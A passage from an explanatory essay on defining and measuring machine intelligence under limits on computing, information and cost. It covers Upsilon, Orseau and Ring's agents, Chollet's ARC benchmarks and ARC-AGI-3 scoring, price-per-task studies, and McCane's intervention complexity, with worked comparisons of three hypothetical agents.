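The formula has no separate term for the agent's choices, because the agent's actions are part of what the environment computes. Programmers design only the initial program $\pi_1$. The best agent is the initial program of at most $l$ bits with the highest value. Without this limit, the best program might be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring interpret $l$ as the amount of code that programmers are willing to write. The agent can grow beyond this length after it starts.

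They illustrate the idea with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells and earns a utility of 1 as long as a particular pattern, its "heart", survives. Gliders, small moving patterns, may arrive from outside and destroy it. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four time steps, so one starting 100 cells away diagonally arrives after about 400. An agent that needs 1,000 time steps to work out how to avoid it is too late. The best initial square would have to compute its defence in time, using the same cells it is trying to protect.

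An agent of this kind can also improve the device that runs it, for example by building a faster processor. The formula would count both the benefit and the time lost in building it. This is the only definition so far that covers a program that rents processors with money from its environment.

The time limit is now part of $\rho$, which determines how fast agents run. A slow, careful program will do well if $\rho$ gives most of its weight to worlds that run a million steps of the agent's program before anything else happens, while a quick one will do well if most of the weight goes to worlds that run only ten. Someone still has to choose these weights, and the choice is harder to see than an explicit limit of $t$ steps. Orseau and Ring allow $\rho$ to be either a universal mixture or an accurate model of the real world. An accurate model would at least make the amount of computing realistic,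 but nobody has one detailed enough to calculate a score for a real machine.

### The three agents under a budget

An explicit limit is much easier to apply to the worked example. The exhaustive agent needs 1,000,000 steps per decision, the learning agent 1,000 and the fixed-response agent one. If an agent that runs out of time earns nothing, the scores are:

| Steps allowed per decision | Exhaustive | Learning | Fixed-response |
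|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | **0.30** |
| 10,000 | 0 | **0.70** | 0.30 |
| 10,000,000 | **0.875** | 0.70 | 0.30 |

**Each agent wins under some budget.** The fixed-response agent comes first with any budget below 1,000 steps, the learning agent from 1,000 to 999,999, and the exhaustive agent from 1,000,000 upwards. Setting a budget therefore doesn't always put the exhaustive agent first, as $\Upsilon$ does, or the fixed-response agent first, as dividing by steps does.

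The sudden jumps come from assuming that an unfinished computation scores 0. With 999,999 steps the exhaustive agent scores 0, and one more step raises its score to 0.875. A better-designed search would record the best action found so far and return it when time ran out, so its score would rise gradually. The scores also depend on the default action. If the machine takes the fixed-response agent's action whenever a program runs out of time, all three agents score 0.30 with a budget of 100 steps.

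A tester who doesn't want to pick one budget can use several. Schaul and colleagues describe a scheme in which about half the environments get a basic time budget, a quarter get twice as much, an eighth get four times as much, and so on. If the budget is counted in steps per decision and the basic budget is one step, the learning agent gets enough steps in one environment out of 1,024, and the exhaustive agent in one out of 1,048,576. The learning agent's score falls to 0.0007 and the exhaustive agent's to 0.0000008, while the fixed-response agent's stays at 0.30.

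These scores are almost the same as those we get by dividing $\Upsilon$ by the number of steps, because the chance that a randomly chosen budget is large enough for an agent halves whenever the number of steps it needs doubles. Dividing by steps therefore amounts to assuming that large budgets are rare. With a basic budget of 1,000 steps, the learning agent always finishes and scores highest, at 0.70. It also scores highest if the tester gives equal weight to the 30 budgets 1, 2, 4, ..., $2^{29}$ steps, with 0.47 against 0.30 for the fixed-response agent and 0.29 for the exhaustive one.

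## 2019–2026: Efficiency as the quantity that is tested

A tester can also limit the information an agent receives instead of its time or computing steps. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A system scores well if it reaches a given level of skill with little prior knowledge and experience. His formula has no term for the computation a system uses.

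The ARC benchmarks are based on this definition. They compare AI systems with people, and their current versions report either the cost of a run or the number of actions it took.

### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet thinks tests of skill alone are misleading, because a developer can raise a system's skill by building in knowledge or adding training data. He imagines a table that stores past situations with the right responses and treats each new situation like the most similar one it has stored. With unlimited data, the table could master any video game. OpenAI Five came close to this. It beat top players at the game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play, but within days of its public release, ordinary players found strategies that reliably beat it.

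$\Upsilon$ deals with only half of this problem, because it penalizes an agent for learning slowly during the test but not for bringing a table of answers to it.

Chollet's stated objection to Legg and Hutter is different. They place every agent on a single absolute scale, while he thinks any measure of intelligence needs a particular range of tasks, and that human tasks are the only range we can meaningfully assess today. He appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that all optimization methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. He concludes that human intelligence must be specialized too. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route.

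The theorem isn't an objection to $\Upsilon$, because $\Upsilon$ gives environments unequal weights. The argument about the range of tasks is stronger, because choosing a reference machine already favours some tasks over others, and Chollet at least makes his choice openly. But his scale can't rank a system whose abilities lie outside the range he chose.

### What the formula divides by

Chollet distinguishes an intelligent system from the *skill programs* it produces. During training, the system sees situations from a task, responds, receives feedback and revises its skill program. The final program must then handle new situations without further help. In machine learning, the training method would be the intelligent system and the trained network the skill program.

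The system's intelligence is

$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T} \left[ \omega_T \cdot \theta_T \sum_{C} P_C \cdot \frac{\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}} \right]$$

The average covers all tasks $T$ in the chosen range. $\theta_T$ is the skill level that counts as solving the task, and $\omega_T$ is the value the evaluator places on solving it. $P_C$ is the probability of the training sequence $C$, and the sum includes only sequences that lead the system to a solution.

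The terms in the fraction compare program lengths, using Kolmogorov complexity. Each is a share of the length of the shortest program that solves the task:

- *Priors* are the share that the system's initial state already supplies.
- *Experience* adds up the relevant information that is new to the system at each training step. If the system fails to absorb something, it counts again the next time it appears.
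- *Generalization difficulty* is the share still missing when we combine the initial system with the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training.

To score the three agents from the worked example, we have to invent figures for a single task with $\omega_T \cdot \theta_T = 1$. Let the shortest solution be 100 bits long. The exhaustive and learning agents both start with 20 of these bits. The training data contain another 30, and the last 50 are in neither the agents' starting knowledge nor the data. The exhaustive agent absorbs the data in one pass, but the learning agent needs three.

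| Agent | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Score | Steps per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1,000,000 |
| Learning | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1,000 |
| Fixed-response | – | – | – | 0 | 1 |

The fixed-response agent scores 0 whether or not its response solves the task. If the response fails, the sum contains no successful training sequences. If it succeeds, the agent had the solution from the start, so the generalization difficulty is 0. Block's look-up table scores about 0 for the same reason.

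Built-in knowledge lowers a score in two ways. If the exhaustive agent started with 10 of the 50 missing bits, its priors would rise to 0.3 and its generalization difficulty would fall to 0.4, so it would score 0.67 instead of 1.

### Computing as an optional extra

The exhaustive agent comes first again because the formula ignores its million steps. Chollet knew that he was leaving out computing. He lists several other kinds of efficiency that a definition could include:

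- the computing that a skill program uses when it runs
- the computing that the system uses to produce the skill program
- time
- energy
- risk, since collecting experience can be dangerous

He suggests adding them to the formula, for example as a penalty, and expects them to become relevant in specialized applications. He left them out because he considered efficiency with information the most useful target for AI research at the time.

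Chollet also remarks that efficiency with information is often a proxy for efficiency with energy and risk. This is reasonable for an animal, which has to spend energy and risk meeting predators in order to learn. It doesn't hold for a program that tests billions of possible rules against three examples, because the program uses very little data but a great deal of energy.

The learning agent would overtake the exhaustive one if the evaluator subtracted a fixed penalty of more than about 0.00000055 for each step per decision.

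### Cost per task on the ARC grids

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula exactly, since it relies on Kolmogorov complexity. His paper therefore introduces a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one task, the rule is to complete a symmetrical pattern.

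The test controls both quantities in the denominator of the formula. Each task comes with only a few examples, which limits experience, and Chollet lists the prior knowledge the tasks assume, such as counting, simple geometry and the idea of an object. The score is the share of tasks solved, so a test-taker can use any amount of computing without losing points.

The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now publishes a chart of each system's score against the cost of the run.

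*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI spent about \$3,000 per task to run a high-compute version of its model o3. A later Google model scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1 at \$0.52 per task, nearly 6,000 times less, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

These figures include the computing used during the test, at the provider's price, but not the earlier training. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that developers have, deliberately or not, trained leading models on large numbers of similar tasks. As evidence, it cites an earlier Gemini model whose reasoning used ARC's colour numbering, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. In Chollet's formula, such training would raise a model's priors and lower its generalization difficulty. A model could therefore become much cheaper per task yet score lower under the definition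 of intelligence that the test is based on.

### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report on that year's contest, calls efficiency "a fundamental aspect in the measurement of intelligence". In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 to test efficiency more directly. It consists of small video games on a 64 × 64 grid. Players receive no instructions and have to work out what the controls do and how to win.

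*ARC-AGI-3* names data, time, computing and risk as resources that an intelligent system should save, but reduces them all to the number of actions. An action is a move that affects the game. Reasoning steps, calls to other software and retries inside the model are not counted. The game also pauses until the player acts, as environments do in Legg and Hutter's setting.

Ten people try each game. For each level, the baseline is the number of actions taken by a roughly average finisher, such as the third best of four or five. If the baseline is $h$ actions and the AI system takes $a$, its score for the level is

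$$S = \min\left(1.15, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

*VISTA* (2026), a paper about a system for playing the games, takes this version from the official scoring program. The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* puts the cap inside the square, which would allow a score of 132%, but that paper's text gives the maximum as 115%.

In the foundation's example, a person completes a level in 10 actions and an AI system takes 100. The system scores $(10/100)^2$, or 1%. Without the square it would score 10%, and the foundation thought a linear rule was too generous to inefficient play.

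Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Take a system that completes the first four levels in 10, 20, 20 and 40 actions, where the baseline is always 10, and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is

$$\frac{1 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 0.25 + 3 \cdot 0.25 + 4 \cdot 0.0625 + 5 \cdot 0}{15} = 0.167$$

No game score can exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 10/15 here. This cap keeps a system from making up for failed levels by playing a few others very fast. The total score is the average over all games.

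The cost of computing affects the official test indirectly. A full run of a leading model costs tens of thousands of dollars, so the foundation stops a system once it has taken five times as many actions as the human median. A system that takes ten times as many therefore gets 0 instead of the 1% in the example. The foundation considers the difference negligible because squaring leaves such scores close to zero anyway.

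Like $\Upsilon$, the scoring rule penalizes brute force only when the system searches by taking actions in the game. If the exhaustive agent completes a level in 10 actions and the learning agent takes 20, the exhaustive agent scores 100% and the learning agent 25%, even though the exhaustive agent computed 10,000,000 steps and the learning agent 20,000.

When the foundation released the test, the best AI system was Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which scored 0.5%. At least two of the ten people who tried each game completed every level. In September 2026, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the new model scored 62.7% with standard software around it and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory.

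Both figures for GPT-6 Astra count only actions, not the computing between them, the training, or the engineers' work on the surrounding software. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with surrounding software built for such games, but in another game the same software left its score at 0%. The foundation leaves systems designed for its games out of its official ranking because their scores partly measure the intelligence of their designers.

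### Price per token and price per task

Cost in dollars seems to be a more complete measure than actions, but it depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens used. A token is a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, and AI companies charge by the token. Suppose two models solve the same task. One costs \$10 per million tokens and uses 1,000 tokens, so the task costs 1 cent. The other costs \$2 per million and uses 10,000, so the task costs 2 cents, twice as much even though each token costs a fifth as much. Neither price measures the number of computing steps, because a larger model usually needs more steps for each token.

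Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of completing whole benchmarks. They collected token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used. Their largest sample, for a set of hard science questions called GPQA-Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models. The smallest, for programming tasks, has 21 prices for 19 models. For each benchmark, they estimated how fast the cost fell among models with the same score, leaving out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and performance.

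The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. A factor of about 3 per year is attributed to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. Over the same period, the cost of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, because the models were larger and produced longer reasoning. At these rates, if testing the best model costs \$100 this year, matching its score next year will cost \$10 to \$20, but testing next year's best model will cost \$300 to \$1,800.

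So we could describe the same period as one of rapidly rising or rapidly falling efficiency. On GPQA-Diamond, higher spending accompanied about half of the improvement in scores over time. Gundlach and colleagues recommend that testers always publish the cost of a run, because readers otherwise can't tell better methods from bigger budgets.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) covers the whole market instead of the best offers. It combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale based on 4,605 benchmark scores. For models of equal capability, it estimates that the price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. An index that follows only the prices of existing models fell by just 7% a year. Nearly all of the improvement came from new models that were more capable for a similar price.

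Zhu found no clear trend in the price per completed task. He calculated it in three ways, over different periods. The table gives yearly changes in the logarithm of the price, where −0.69 would mean the price halves.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All months together, from April 2025 | +0.31 | −0.61 to +1.45 |
| 7-month windows, from September 2025 | +0.79 | −0.16 to +1.75 |
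| 13-month windows, from March 2026 | −0.48 | −1.45 to +0.62 |

All three intervals include zero, so the price per task may have risen or fallen. Zhu has withdrawn a result for the price per task that appeared in an earlier version of the paper.

The main weakness is the number of tokens per task, which Zhu's source measured only once for each model, in July or August 2026. He had to assume that it had been the same in every earlier month. Luke Emberson and David Roodman estimate that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, but Zhu can't test their claim because his data cover only 14 of the 87 models on their list of the cheapest options.

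Zhu's intervals would rule out even a fivefold yearly fall in prices, the low end of the range that Gundlach and colleagues found. This doesn't refute their finding, because the studies cover different months and Zhu includes models that nobody looking for the lowest price would choose. There is good evidence that prices fell for buyers who always switch to the cheapest adequate model, but only weak evidence that they fell across the market as a whole.

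Prices are also a poor basis for defining intelligence. If the learning agent earns a reward of 0.70 at a cost of 1 cent per decision and a price war halves that cost, its reward for each cent spent doubles from 0.70 to 1.40, although neither the program nor its behaviour has changed.

### A reward built from a resource

All these tests take the goal as given and measure the resources required to reach it. McCane (2026), in *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, uses those resources to define the reward itself. He starts from $\Upsilon$, where each environment comes with its own reward rule, and asks whether that rule has to be arbitrary.

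His answer depends on a *resource function* $\rho$, which measures an intervention's use of some resource, such as program length, running time or energy. For each choice of $\rho$, the resulting *intervention complexity* serves as a universal reward. McCane gives it five properties: environment-derivedness, universality, minimality, sensitivity and achievement preference. Environment-derivedness means that the reward comes from the environment, without anyone outside it judging which outcomes are good.

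Which solution is more efficient depends on the resource we measure. Suppose one route through a maze takes 12 irregular moves and another takes 40 moves that alternate between up and right. The first route takes fewer actions, but the second probably needs a shorter program, because "repeat up, right 20 times" is shorter than a list of 12 irregular moves.

The choice also determines whether anyone can calculate the measure. McCane proves that a polynomial-time program can compute the version that counts actions. In a maze, for example, the program can explore outwards from the start until it reaches the exit. The version based on program length is uncomputable without an oracle, a hypothetical source of answers that no program can compute. He uses the difference between the values with and without the oracle to measure how much information there is to learn.

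Running time probably falls in between. As with Levin complexity, we could run finitely many programs for a limited time each. This would find the fastest program if the exit is reachable and the maze has no randomness, but it could take exponentially long.

McCane scores agents on two scales. *Competence* compares an agent's performance with the best the oracle could achieve, and *learning efficiency* is how quickly competence improves with experience. As a rough illustration, suppose competence is the smallest possible amount of the resource divided by the amount the agent uses. Suppose also that the shortest route has 10 moves, and that the exhaustive agent finds it while the learning agent takes 20. If the resource is actions, the exhaustive agent scores 1 and the learning agent 0.5. If the resource is computing steps, the minimum is 10, for a program that has the route stored, so the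 exhaustive agent scores 10/10,000,000 and the learning agent 10/20,000. The learning agent is then 500 times more competent, and the ideal agent is a program that only repeats a stored answer.

The reward is "canonical" only after someone has chosen $\rho$, which McCane acknowledges by presenting a family of rewards instead of one. His proposal simplifies the problem by replacing a choice among all possible goals with a choice among a few resources, but in the maze example, this choice can still reverse a ranking.

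### Other recent definitions with a budget

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) defines *intelligence density* as the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce, divided by the length of the system's complete description. If all answers count as independent and the logarithm is base 2, a table with 1,024 answers of 10 bits each has a density of about 0.001, and a table with a million answers of 20 bits each has a density of about 0.000001. The density of a 1,000-bit program that computes the same answers rises from 0.01 to 0.02, because the program's length stays fixed as the number of answers grows.

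This penalizes Block's look-up table heavily, which a penalty on steps doesn't do. But it barely penalizes exhaustive search, which takes very little code and can run for an astronomical time without lowering its density.

The definitions in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) limit both the length of the input and the amount of work done on it. The paper also separates two roles that a single machine usually plays. It measures description length with a fixed universal machine, but counts the computing steps of the system under study. Under $\Upsilon$, a tester who replaced the reference machine with a realistic model of an agent's hardware would also change the weight of every environment. Keeping the two machines separate avoids this, although the choice of universal machine still affects the results.

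A budget can also make a score computable. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that a program can calculate an agent's expected reward over a limited number of cycles, assuming finitely many actions and observations, probabilities and rewards that are computable fractions, and a cap on the agent's computing per step. The paper also shows that limiting the number of cycles isn't enough on its own. Without the cap on computing, calculating the score could require solving the halting problem.
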